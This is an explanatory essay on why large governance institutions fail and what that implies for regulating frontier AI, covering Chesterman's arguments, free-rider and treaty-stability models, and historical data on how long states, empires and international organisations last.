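# Why large governance institutions fail, and what that implies for regulating powerful AI

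## What it means to say that large institutions fail

A governance institution is a standing body or set of rules that makes decisions binding on many parties. States are governance institutions, as are the regulators they set up and the organisations they create by treaty. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) says that institutions in general organise participation, incentives, information and authority, and together these turn individual actions into collective results. Historians, economists and political scientists have offered many explanations of why institutions fail at this. Researchers in AI governance now borrow from those explanations. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of that field's literature, lists theory and historical case studies among its sources of lessons.

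The most pessimistic of those lessons is a short argument.

1. Institutions have tended to fail as the collective problems they faced grew.
2. Governing powerful AI is a very large collective problem.
3. So institutions will probably fail to govern powerful AI.

Both premises sound plausible. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "large" and "fail" mean, and each word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

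### Chesterman's version

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, made a closely related case in an essay for Just Security, an online law and policy forum, and in a book chapter, *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2026). The essay starts from a mismatch. Since about 2016 companies and governments have produced a great many principles and frameworks for AI, while developers have released more powerful products ever more quickly. Chesterman blames three factors:

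- Power has moved from public to private hands. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine learning models. By 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.
- Most states hesitate to regulate the industry hard, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere.
- Global processes for handling collective action problems work badly. Climate change is Chesterman's main example.

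The "tragedy" is that the parties best placed to regulate AI have little wish to do so, while those that most want regulation can't bring it about. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) puts technology companies in the first group and ordinary users in the second.

Only the point about global processes resembles the historical premise of the three-step argument, since private power and competition between jurisdictions could block the regulation of even a fairly small industry. Chesterman also does not predict failure. The Just Security essay proposes an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and acknowledges that a crisis might change everyone's incentives.

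In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) stresses how much power states still have. The United States has used export controls on advanced chips to limit who gets the computing power that leading AI models require. In January 2025 the Biden administration also adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work), but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A state's decision not to use a power is a different obstacle from the loss of that power.

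For now, a few companies, mainly in two countries, build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China, though *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a day earlier that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures for the market, including one in which training costs drop sharply and more companies catch up. But people also use AI, and face its risks, in countries that build none of it, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may look for a more permissive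 one.

### Collective action and the power to compel

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group benefits if all contribute, but each member does better by leaving the contributing to others. A member who enjoys the shared benefit without contributing is a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that tend to produce free riding: what each member receives depends mainly on the others' contributions, each member would probably lose more by contributing than they would get back, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do.

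A small example shows how the incentives work. Suppose ten farmers share a marsh. Each farmer who helps to drain it gives up $100 worth of time and adds $300 to the value of the land, which all ten share equally. A farmer who works gets back only $30 of that $300, so working leaves him $70 worse off than staying at home, however many others work. Yet if all ten work, each gains $200, compared with nothing if nobody does. A farmer gains the most, $270, by staying at home while the other nine work.

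Enforcement can make working the better choice. If the village fines absentees $80, a farmer who stays home while nine others work ends up with $190, less than the $200 from joining in. Any fine above $70 has the same effect, provided the farmers expect the village to collect it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes recommended a similar remedy, a sovereign strong enough to make obedience the better choice for each subject. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone has to pay for the watching and punishing, so the group has replaced its free rider problem with a milder one.

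A state can tax, fine or otherwise punish people who never agreed to a rule, which is how most countries pay for street lighting and national defence. Nobody has comparable power over states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) pairs standard collective action problems with the remedy each one lacks. For public goods, which people can enjoy without paying, the standard remedy is taxation. For climate change and disarmament, the missing remedy is an enforceable agreement between sovereign states.

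A treaty body usually has only the powers that its members lend it. Its decisions may legally bind them, but it has no police and often depends on them to carry out any penalty. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, finds that most international institutions lack the means to constrain either states or the AI industry, and that the United Nations generally cannot override governments on technology. Companies are even harder to constrain because they are not members. Chesterman notes that in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN member states committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. The European Union is an important exception because its members have empowered it to make laws that apply directly to companies.

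How much compulsion AI would need is less clear than the farmers' case suggests. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that it argues for the structure of the AI problem but does not derive it, and that the problem may be one of assurance. In an assurance problem, each developer would prefer to slow down if it were confident that its rivals would too, so good information about rivals can achieve much of what a fine would. Such information is scarce because software is hard to verify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that even a company that sincerely wants to maintain safety standards can't credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement.

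### Four kinds of scale

Scale means the size of a collective problem, and a problem can be big in at least four ways.

One is the number of parties who must each decide whether to contribute or comply. David Hume, whose *Treatise* (1739–40) is the source of the drainage example, thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow, because each can see that the project will fail if he does not do his share. He argued that a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others.

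One measure of an institution's size is the territory or population that a single authority has to administer. In 1858 the British Crown took over the East India Company's territories, armies and administrative machinery. The Crown then had far more to administer, but it did not need the agreement of any additional government.

Stakes are what the parties stand to gain or lose. They can be extremely high even when a collective problem has only two parties, the minimum. In a 1953 speech to the UN about atomic weapons, President Eisenhower described "two atomic colossi" facing each other across a trembling world.

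Speed of change is how fast the thing being governed changes while the institution is deciding. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and legislators hurried to fit generative AI into the text before adopting it in 2024. The EU's membership and territory stayed the same throughout.

The number of parties and the size of the stakes can vary independently, and they can have opposite effects on cooperation. More parties generally means more temptation to free ride. Higher stakes can make cheating more tempting, but they can also make contributing worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses policing as an example. One of millions of taxpayers may prefer not to pay for the police, but where there are no police, the same person may gladly join a small local patrol, because safety matters greatly and each member makes a noticeable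 difference. A problem with very high stakes and very few parties may therefore be easier to solve than a trivial one that involves thousands.

### Two kinds of failure

An institution's termination is its end, through dissolution, conquest, replacement or lapse. For example, Britain decided after the Indian Rebellion of 1857 that it could no longer leave so much power in private hands, and it dissolved the East India Company through the Government of India Act 1858.

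An institution is ineffective when it still exists but does not change behaviour as intended. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, member states undertook to make armed forces available to the Security Council, on terms that they would negotiate "as soon as possible". The United Nations and Article 43 both still exist, but according to Chesterman, member states have not concluded a single such agreement.

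Survival is thus poor evidence that an institution works. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed nearly 38 per cent of them as "zombies", which keep offices and meet occasionally but make little progress on their mandates. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, went dormant four months after its founding. Its members held meetings until 1994, tried and failed to hold a summit in 2001, and did not meet in full again until 2012. A list that recorded only when organisations were founded or dissolved would show it as surviving throughout. The true share of ineffective organisations could well be higher, because Gray's "alive" category requires only an annual meeting and some progress, and the organisations in it vary widely in what they achieve.

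A busy organisation may produce work with little substantive impact, as Gray (2026) warns in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. International AI governance may already be an example. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi complains of an excess of principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority. If he is right, the number of new AI institutions is a poor measure of whether anyone's behaviour has changed.

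Termination need not mean that anything went wrong. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. The organisation allocated the money and monitored national recoveries, but it lost its main purpose once the aid ran down. In 1961 its members turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with new tasks. A count of terminations could reasonably include this case, but it would be odd to cite it as a warning.

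### When the words change meaning

The three-step argument applies a general tendency to a single case. Most large governance institutions have failed, and an institution to govern AI would be one, so it would probably fail too. The inference is good only if "large governance institution" and "fail" mean the same thing in every step.

The following argument fails because it treats two kinds of scale as one. Large groups find it harder than small ones to share the cost of a common project, and AI could do enormous damage, so institutions will probably fail to govern AI. Both premises may well be true, but the first is about the number of parties and the second is about the stakes, so together they don't support the conclusion. The conclusion would need evidence that institutions do worse as the stakes rise, or that governing AI requires the cooperation of very many parties.

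The meaning of "failure" can also shift unnoticed. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, according to *Death of international organizations*. That figure measures how many organisations ended, not how many were ineffective, so it doesn't show that a treaty on AI would fail to restrain developers. A much lower death rate wouldn't be reassuring either, since a treaty organisation can keep meeting for decades without restraining anybody.

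Combining four kinds of scale with two kinds of failure gives eight versions of the historical premise, and AI fits some much better than others. Governing AI looks like a very large problem in its stakes and speed. The number of parties looks small if the institution has to bind only the leading developers and the two governments that host most of them, but it becomes large if training becomes cheap, as in the future Gahntz describes, or if the aim is to control everyone who might misuse a capable model. Territory and population matter less to a national regulator that supervises a handful of companies than to one that tries to police every use of their products.

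Chesterman's appeal to climate change has the same problem. Emissions, unlike frontier AI, come from an immense number of sources. Chesterman also says that climate change is slow and scientists broadly agree about it, whereas AI moves fast and there is no such consensus. Governments acted swiftly on ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, which involved nearly all the same states, so the number of states cannot by itself explain the failure on climate. The lack of any authority that can compel sovereign states is a serious obstacle for AI as well as climate, but it would hinder action on any cross-border problem, whatever its size.

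For AI, ineffectiveness is the most important kind of failure. An agency that lasted a century without ever preventing a dangerous release would have failed, but an agency could close after ten years without having failed if the danger had passed. Termination is far easier to study because a dissolution or conquest usually has a recorded date, whereas judging ineffectiveness requires estimating what the parties would have done without the institution.

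## How long states, empires and international bodies have lasted

Researchers have collected the start and end dates of hundreds of states and international organisations. These dates give a rough idea of how likely an institution is to end over a given period. They can also be used to compare the lifespans of large and small institutions, and the historical premise depends on that comparison.

### Empires in the atlas

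The political scientist Rein Taagepera used historical atlases to plot how empires grew and shrank. Atlases give each state its own colour, so he treated each coloured patch as a polity (an independent political unit of any kind) and measured its area at successive dates. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) defines a polity's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size. The median duration for 78 major polities that had run their full course was 130 years, and only sixteen lasted 300 years or more.

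This measure excludes much of an empire's history. The Ottoman state existed for just over 600 years, but Taagepera counts only 390 of them, because for the rest it was either still growing to half of its peak territory or had shrunk below that level. The measure is more useful for finding how long an empire stayed dominant than for finding when it ended.

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analyzed 41 empires from Taagepera's earlier tables, all from between 3000 BC and AD 600, and found a mean lifespan of about 220 years. The distribution of lifespans was close to exponential, the shape produced by a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that a surviving institution ends in the next period. At a constant hazard rate, a 200-year-old empire would be no more likely to fall next year than a 20-year-old one.

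Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from a list that economists had compiled to study trade. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of about 207 years, so the fit is very good. A formal test also found no significant departure from the exponential curve. As Ciliberti acknowledges, passing such a test doesn't prove that the curve is right. The test was also lenient, because Ciliberti set the curve's average using the same data.

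Taagepera's figures also happen to fit a constant hazard. With a median of 130 years, about 20 per cent of polities should reach 300 years. That is about sixteen of the 78, which is the number Taagepera counted.

### Why the averages disagree

Some of the gap between 130, 220 and 298 years comes from comparing medians with means. A few very long-lived states pull a mean upwards. If a state's chance of ending is the same every year, Arbesman's mean of 220 years implies a median of about 152, which isn't far from Taagepera's 130.

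The rest comes from decisions about which states to include and when each began and ended. The list Ciliberti used counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire that lasted well over a thousand years, but it lists every Chinese dynasty separately. Taagepera counted successive regimes as one if they ruled basically the same territory and the gap between them was short compared with the life of the earlier one. Under that rule, the Manchu dynasty and today's People's Republic are a single polity, despite the revolution, warlord era, Japanese invasion and civil war between them.

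Luke Kemp, a researcher associated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has compiled a larger list, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), which covers more than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021. An "ending" can be a total collapse of government and society, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp took the dates from historians, who rarely define the end of a state, so the dataset doesn't apply a single threshold. CSER's *Key concepts* describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

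Kemp drew on the dataset for a book, *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Kemp puts the average lifespan of all states at about 326 years, according to an Open Forum essay on the book, and that of "mega-empires" at 155 years, according to a Peace Magazine review.

Estimates of how long states last depend heavily on whether a change of dynasty counts as an ending. Suppose three families rule the same country in turn, each for 200 years, and the same tax offices and courts operate throughout. A historian who counts dynasties will record three states that lasted 200 years each, while one who counts territories will record a single state that lasted 600. The annual death rate for states will be three times as high in the first historian's records.

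Both historians are right, but they measure different things. A count of dynasties shows how long ruling groups keep power. A count of territories is usually a better guide to whether rules will go on being enforced, because that depends more on tax offices and courts than on the ruling family.

Data on how long states last can mislead, since a state can drop a rule and carry on. The American controls on AI model weights barely outlasted the administration that issued them, but no dataset of state lifespans would show the change, because the United States still exists.

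### Whether states age

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, disputed that a state's risk of ending stays constant as it ages. They analysed hundreds of premodern states with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off.

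According to Kemp in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), the team's own list had 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. The team ran the same analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a database that historians and archaeologists maintain, and found a similar pattern.

A state's risk of ending eventually stops rising as it ages, so a few states last a very long time. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anybody lives much past 100.

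Kemp reports that the ageing trend remained when the team excluded dynasties. Dynasties run out of heirs and fight over successions, so a list with many of them could show ageing even if the states they ruled did not age.

Two other worries are harder to dismiss. First, Seshat was one of the sources for Kemp's list, so the agreement between the two datasets is weaker confirmation than it looks. Second, short-lived states are easy to leave out. One of Kemp's criteria for statehood is that institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This is sensible, but it will tend to exclude conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died. If a list is missing many of the states that collapsed early, young states will look safer than they were, and risk will seem to rise with age.

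Ciliberti's list includes some very short-lived empires, such as the Third Reich, and a constant hazard fits it well. So the dispute about ageing may partly be about which short-lived states to count. But Ciliberti's test was not designed to detect a hazard that rises for two centuries and then flattens, and could easily have missed one. The evidence for ageing is suggestive but not conclusive.

### From lifespans to odds

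With a constant hazard, an average lifespan converts easily into odds. If the mean is 220 years, the hazard is 1/220, or about 0.45 per cent a year. The chance of ending within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/220)

where e is about 2.718. For 20 years this gives 1 − e^(−0.091), which is about 9 per cent. For 100 years it gives 1 − e^(−0.455), or about 37 per cent. (Multiplying 0.45 by 100 would give 45 per cent, which is too high, because a state that has already ended can't end again.)

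The table does the same sum for the other averages.

| Average lifespan | Whose figure | Ends within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 years | Kemp, mega-empires | 3% | 12% | 48% |
| 220 years | Arbesman | 2% | 9% | 37% |
| 298 years | Ciliberti | 2% | 6% | 29% |
| 326 years | Kemp, all states | 2% | 6% | 26% |

The choice of dataset greatly changes the estimated chance that a state will survive a century, but barely changes its chance of surviving five years. By any of these averages, a state that sets out to supervise AI developers for the next five years will almost certainly still exist when that period ends. If Scheffer and colleagues are right about ageing, a new institution's odds are even better, because its first decades are the safest.

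An arrangement is more likely to fail if it depends on several states at once. Suppose an agreement needs both of its two parties to achieve its purpose. If each has a 9 per cent chance of ending within 20 years, independently of the other, the chance that at least one ends is about 17 per cent. Failure is also more likely if the task has no end. At Arbesman's rate, about 90 per cent of states end within 500 years, so no one should expect a single state to guard a permanently dangerous technology, and a successor would have to take over the job.

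These odds probably exaggerate the danger to a large modern state, because most of the states they are based on were premodern, and many had neighbours who could and did invade. They are close to useless for predicting how long a regulator will last, because a legislature can quickly abolish an agency by passing a law.

The historical death rate of states is a weak argument against national regulation on the timescale that matters for AI policy. The risk that a government changes its policy within five years is surely much greater than 2 per cent.

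### Whether size shortens life

None of this shows that large institutions do worse than small ones. The simplest version of that claim is that empires with more territory fall sooner.

Taagepera writes that an empire's "durability does not seem to be tied to size." He gives no statistic for this, but the long-run record supports it. Egypt covered about 250,000 square kilometres when it unified around 3000 BC, and the British Empire covered about 35 million in 1920, roughly 140 times as much. If extra territory reliably shortened an empire's life, later empires should have been much shorter-lived than early ones, but Taagepera found no trend in duration across the 5,000 years.

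*Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a digital atlas of more than 1,600 political entities, found the same thing with far more cases. It examined the nearly 700 that reached at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years. Polities grew dramatically larger after 500 BC but did not last longer, and most, including the largest, lasted a few centuries. Very large states also did not last correspondingly long in Bennett's simulation of empires, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. The comparison is less reliable for ancient polities. Bennett and colleagues warn that the apparently stable borders of early Egypt may reflect a shortage of records.

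Direct comparisons of large and small states point in opposite directions:

- Kemp's averages make the biggest empires look fragile, at 155 years against 326 for states in general. CSER defines mega-empires as those that exceeded a million square kilometres, and lists 59 of them.
- *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter from a 2024 book by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, makes them look robust. The top empires lasted about 180 years at half their maximum size. When the authors included lesser but still major states, the figure dropped to 100.

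Different definitions could explain some of this. Taagepera and Nemčok count only the time an empire spends above half its peak, while Kemp counts from the accepted founding date to the accepted end. CSER also maintains several versions of the data with slightly different definitions of an ending, so the 155 and 326 figures may not be strictly comparable.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because conquering a million square kilometres takes time. Most states that fall in their first few decades never get that large, so they are counted as small, which makes large empires look longer-lived than their size alone would make them. Kemp's result is more striking because it goes against that bias. However, the largest empires include the Mongols, the Göktürks and the early caliphates, which expanded extremely fast. The Mongol Empire passed 20 million square kilometres within about 60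 years of Genghis Khan's unification of Mongolia, and broke up about 50 years after that. It's hard to say whether its size or its rapid expansion caused the breakup.

Taagepera did find that polities which expanded more slowly tended to last longer. The average relationship was roughly

duration = 25 × √(rise time)

where the rise time is the number of years a polity took to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its maximum size. A polity that took 16 years to rise would last about 100, and one that took 100 years would last about 250. But the correlation was weak, and some of it is built into the definitions. The clock for duration starts at 50 per cent of maximum size, so the later part of a slow rise automatically counts towards a long duration.

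Following each state year by year would be a better test than comparing averages, because it could show whether larger states were more likely to end than smaller ones of the same age, in the same region and with the same technology.

Size could still be dangerous to empires despite the flat trend. Taagepera credits the jump in empire sizes around 600 BC to better administration at a distance. Persia, for example, used relay stations to speed up its messages and found ways to give governors real power without letting them become independent princes. The telegraph later helped the European empires govern at a distance. If states tend to break up when they grow too large for their communications, rulers will expand about as far as their communications allow, and further once they have the telegraph. Empires in every period would then run similar risks and last for similar lengths of time. The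 record would show no link between size and lifespan, even though growing too large would have endangered any of them.

The flat trend does rule out the cruder idea that political institutions can't hold together beyond some fixed size. States have grown many times larger than any limit that applied in 600 BC.

### Fewer and larger states

The world's political units have become steadily fewer and larger. Taagepera measured this with an "effective number" of polities, which gives more weight to bigger ones. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each polity's share of the world's land. Three polities of equal size give an effective number of 3, while one with half the land and two with a quarter each give about 2.7.

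Before the first states formed, the effective number of polities by area may have been close to a million, though that estimate rests on a rough guess about how much land a band or village controlled. By 1995 it was 24, up from its lowest value of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was near its peak. By population, the effective number fell from about a thousand to 15. The decline has been roughly exponential, with big reversals whenever empires broke up.

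Taagepera extended the curve and got a single world polity around the year 4000. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, moved the date to 4600 and stressed that projections are not predictions. Their warning is sound. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but there has been none since 1991.

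The consolidation of states into larger ones is hard to reconcile with the idea that large institutions are especially prone to fail. If large states were much worse at surviving than small ones, small states should have come to dominate. Instead, individual large states seem to have kept falling at about the same rate as ever, and other large states replaced them. A subject of one of these empires may have lived through its end without ever living outside a large state.

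The trend is weaker when measured by population than by area. The effective number by population has declined little overall since about AD 100, when Han China and Rome were both near their height. Much of the territory that states gained later was tundra and desert, in places like Siberia, northern Canada and the Australian interior, which added little to the work of governing. If population is a better measure of an institution's burden than area, the largest states of the past 1,900 years have surpassed their predecessors by less than their territory suggests.

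### International organisations

A treaty body has no territory, so it can't lose land or be conquered. Its size is usually the number of its members, so how long it lasts is evidence about membership size rather than territorial size.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, studied 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39 per cent, had ended. Calculating the annual rate at which organisations end would also require the age of each one, because an organisation founded in 1850 had 150 more years in which to end than one founded in 2000. Since many of the surviving organisations are young, the share that eventually ends will be higher than 39 per cent.

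Organisations with large and mixed memberships survived better. This runs against the historical premise, at least if scale means the number of parties and failure means termination. A plausible reason is that a large organisation can more easily withstand the loss of a member. If one state leaves a body of four, the other three may see little reason to continue, whereas a body of 150 can usually carry on.

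Some of the association between size and survival may arise because successful organisations attract members as they get older. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and has 193 now, so its size is partly a result of its survival.

A more serious problem is that counting only deaths leaves out the "zombies" described earlier. In Gray's study of international economic organisations, only about half were functioning, roughly a tenth were dead, and the rest were zombies. Counting only the dead ones would miss about four-fifths of the failures.

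This makes Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's result less reassuring. The features that help a large organisation survive might also keep it going when it does nothing useful. Many governments have to agree to close it, and each may find it easier to keep paying a small subscription than to arrange the closure. To conclude that large memberships are good for international governance, one would need evidence that large organisations are less likely to be zombies, as well as less likely to be dead.

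### When a powerful member leaves

Recent US withdrawals are severely testing how international organisations cope with losing a member. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 the administration announced that the country would also leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 directed the government to withdraw from 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The list included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. For the UN entities, "withdrawal" could mean only that the United States would stop taking part or stop paying.

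Past withdrawals give little reason to expect a wave of closures. The United States had already left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and again at the end of 2018. UNESCO survived both departures, and the United States rejoined in 2003 and 2023. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations during the 1930s, but its remaining members did not formally dissolve it until April 1946, years after it had become irrelevant to peace in Europe.

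The WHO has also shrunk but survived so far. The United States had been its largest donor. In May 2025 its members approved a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than originally proposed, and agreed to raise their compulsory contributions. At the same meeting they adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, without American participation.

A member's departure can damage an international body by reducing its funding, but other members can replace at least some of that money. They can't replace a member whose participation is essential. The WHO can still coordinate a vaccination campaign in Africa after the United States has left, if somebody pays for it. The remaining members of the climate convention can keep meeting, but their meetings won't cut American emissions.

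An international body for frontier AI would be closer to the second case, because American companies build so many of the leading models. The relevant timescale would also be much shorter than for empires. The American withdrawal from the WHO took one year from notice to exit, while even the shortest average lifespan in the table gives a state a 97 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the United States left an AI agency, the agency might keep its headquarters, staff and annual meeting for decades, but it would lose its authority over many of the companies its founders had most wanted to supervise.

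## Why agreements get harder to keep as the parties multiply

The World Health Organization could lose its largest donor and keep going because it had so many other members. But a large membership makes it harder to get members to accept sacrifices. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group usually won't act together to pursue a common interest, even if they all agree about what they want. Many social scientists of the time had assumed that they would.

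### Olson on group size

If ten farmers share the marsh, none will put in $100 worth of time to add $300 to the land's value, because each would get back only $30. If two farmers share it, each gets back $150, so both will work without prompting. With a thousand, each gets back 30 cents. Olson's rule is that a member will provide a shared benefit on his own if his fraction of the group's gain is greater than the cost divided by that gain. Here the cost is a third of the gain, so a farmer will do the work alone only if he has more than a third of the land.

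Besides getting a smaller share, each member of a group of thousands has less reason to keep contributing because nobody notices when one stops. In a group of five, the others notice and may stop too, which gives each member a reason to carry on. Organizing also costs more as the group grows, since someone has to find the members, bargain over who pays what and run an office before the group can do much.

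A group can still succeed if one member has an unusually large stake. If one of the ten farmers owns half the marsh, he gets $150 back for his $100 and will do the work himself while the other nine do nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it might explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. This is only a partial solution, because the group comes to depend on the big farmer, and he stops working once his own half of the extra benefit no longer covers the cost, even though more work would still be worthwhile for the group as a whole.

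Where nobody has such a large stake, the group needs what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether each member contributed. The village's $80 fine for absentees was one. Friendship and reputation can also be selective incentives, but only among people who know each other, so Olson thought a large group could use social pressure only if it was a federation of small ones.

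Some of Olson's evidence is weak. The sociologist John James found that in a large bank, the committees that took action averaged 6.5 members and the ones that didn't averaged 14. But the bank's secretary said that committees should be small when you want action, so the figures may reflect what managers believed about size. Olson also quoted George Homans, another sociologist, who observed that civilisations have collapsed one after another while the small group has always held together. This is true of small groups as a kind. Plenty of villages outlive any given empire, but many others vanish while it is still growing. (Olson's later work, on how small groups with narrow interests slow down whole economies, relies on the same idea that they organise more easily than large ones.)

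Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), made a more fundamental objection. The marsh has a fixed value that the farmers divide, so extra farmers shrink everyone's share, whereas an extra ship using a lighthouse takes nothing from the others. For goods like the lighthouse, a larger group may be more likely to succeed, because it is more likely to contain a few people who are keen and rich enough to pay. If one person in a hundred would pay for the whole lighthouse, a group of three has a 3 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance.

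Oliver and Marwell are right about goods that a few members can supply for everybody. If one AI company finds a way to make models reliably honest and publishes it, every other developer can use it. But restraint depends on every developer. If 99 developers hold back a dangerous model and the hundredth releases it, the 99 have achieved very little.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

States can't normally fine each other, so a treaty that requires restraint has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members all prefer to keep it even though no higher authority can force them to. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyses how much such treaties can achieve. A simplified version of its model uses only three numbers.

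Suppose *N* states share a problem. Acting costs a state *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. Since *b* is less than *c*, no state will act alone, but *N* × *b* is more than *c*, so all would gain if all acted. Each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

Let *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5. If a treaty has two members and both act, each gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so neither acts. With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they all act. None of them wants to leave, because the remaining two would then stop acting and the leaver would get 0.

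A treaty of four would give each member more, 1.5, but one member would leave, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to act and the leaver would get 3 without acting. Every larger treaty breaks up for the same reason. The number of members in the stable treaty is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*, which is three whether the world has 3 states or 100.

| | 3 states | 100 states |
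|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable treaty | 3 | 3 |
| Share of states that act | 100% | 3% |
| Payoff to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to each outsider | none exist | 3 |
| Payoff to each state if all acted | 0.5 | 97.5 |
| Total gain, out of the total possible | 1.5 of 1.5 | 292.5 of 9,750 |

With 100 states, the treaty captures 3 per cent of the possible gain, and its members do worse than the states that stayed out.

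The three members stay because each is an essential party, meaning the treaty can't achieve its purpose if any one of them leaves. An essential party can't free ride because leaving would end the benefits. In this model, treaties are harder to keep with more states because some of those states are not essential.

Higher stakes can make cooperation harder to sustain. If *b* rises from 1 to 2 and *c* stays at 2.5, the value of full cooperation among 100 states rises from 97.5 to 197.5 for each state. But two members are now enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable treaty shrinks from three members to two. The problem disappears only if *b* rises above *c*, because every state will then act for its own sake. A government therefore has a reason to prevent a reckless AI training run, with or without a treaty, if it thinks the run would probably harm its own citizens, but it lacks that reason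 if it expects most of the harm to fall on others.

The simple model treats states as identical and lets each choose only once, between acting and doing nothing. In the 1994 article, Barrett used two richer models, one of them with repeated play, and found in both that agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

Treaties often attract nearly every state, even though agreements get harder to keep as the parties multiply. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty can get full participation by asking for very little. Every member then contributes, but each contributes too little. This could be one reason why international organisations with large memberships survive so well. It also means that a long list of signatures, or a good record of compliance, does not prove that a treaty has changed much.

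### When the parties meet again

States deal with each other year after year, so if one cheats today, the others may punish it later. Suppose the same *N* states play the game in every round. Each state cooperates and can see what the others do, but if one ever defects, all of them stop cooperating for good.

A state that keeps cooperating gets *Nb* − *c* in every round. If it defects, it gets (*N* − 1)*b* once and nothing afterwards. Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one, where 0 means that it ignores the future and 1 means that it cares about both equally. Cooperation pays when

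(*Nb* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ (*N* − 1)*b*

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/((*N* − 1)*b*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, three states need a weight of at least 0.75, while a hundred states need only about 0.015. Cooperation is easier in the larger group because a state that defects loses the contributions of 99 others instead of two.

This is the opposite of what the one-shot model implied, and it depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the states will carry out their threat to stop cooperating if any state defects. The threat is believable with three states. If one defects, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they will certainly stop. With 100 states, the remaining 99 could continue and get 96.5 each per round. They would lose all of that by stopping to punish the defector, so they would be strongly tempted to renegotiate instead. Barrett argues that once parties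 can renegotiate, a treaty with three or more of them may be unable to sustain full cooperation. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because deterring free riders then requires penalties too severe to be believable.

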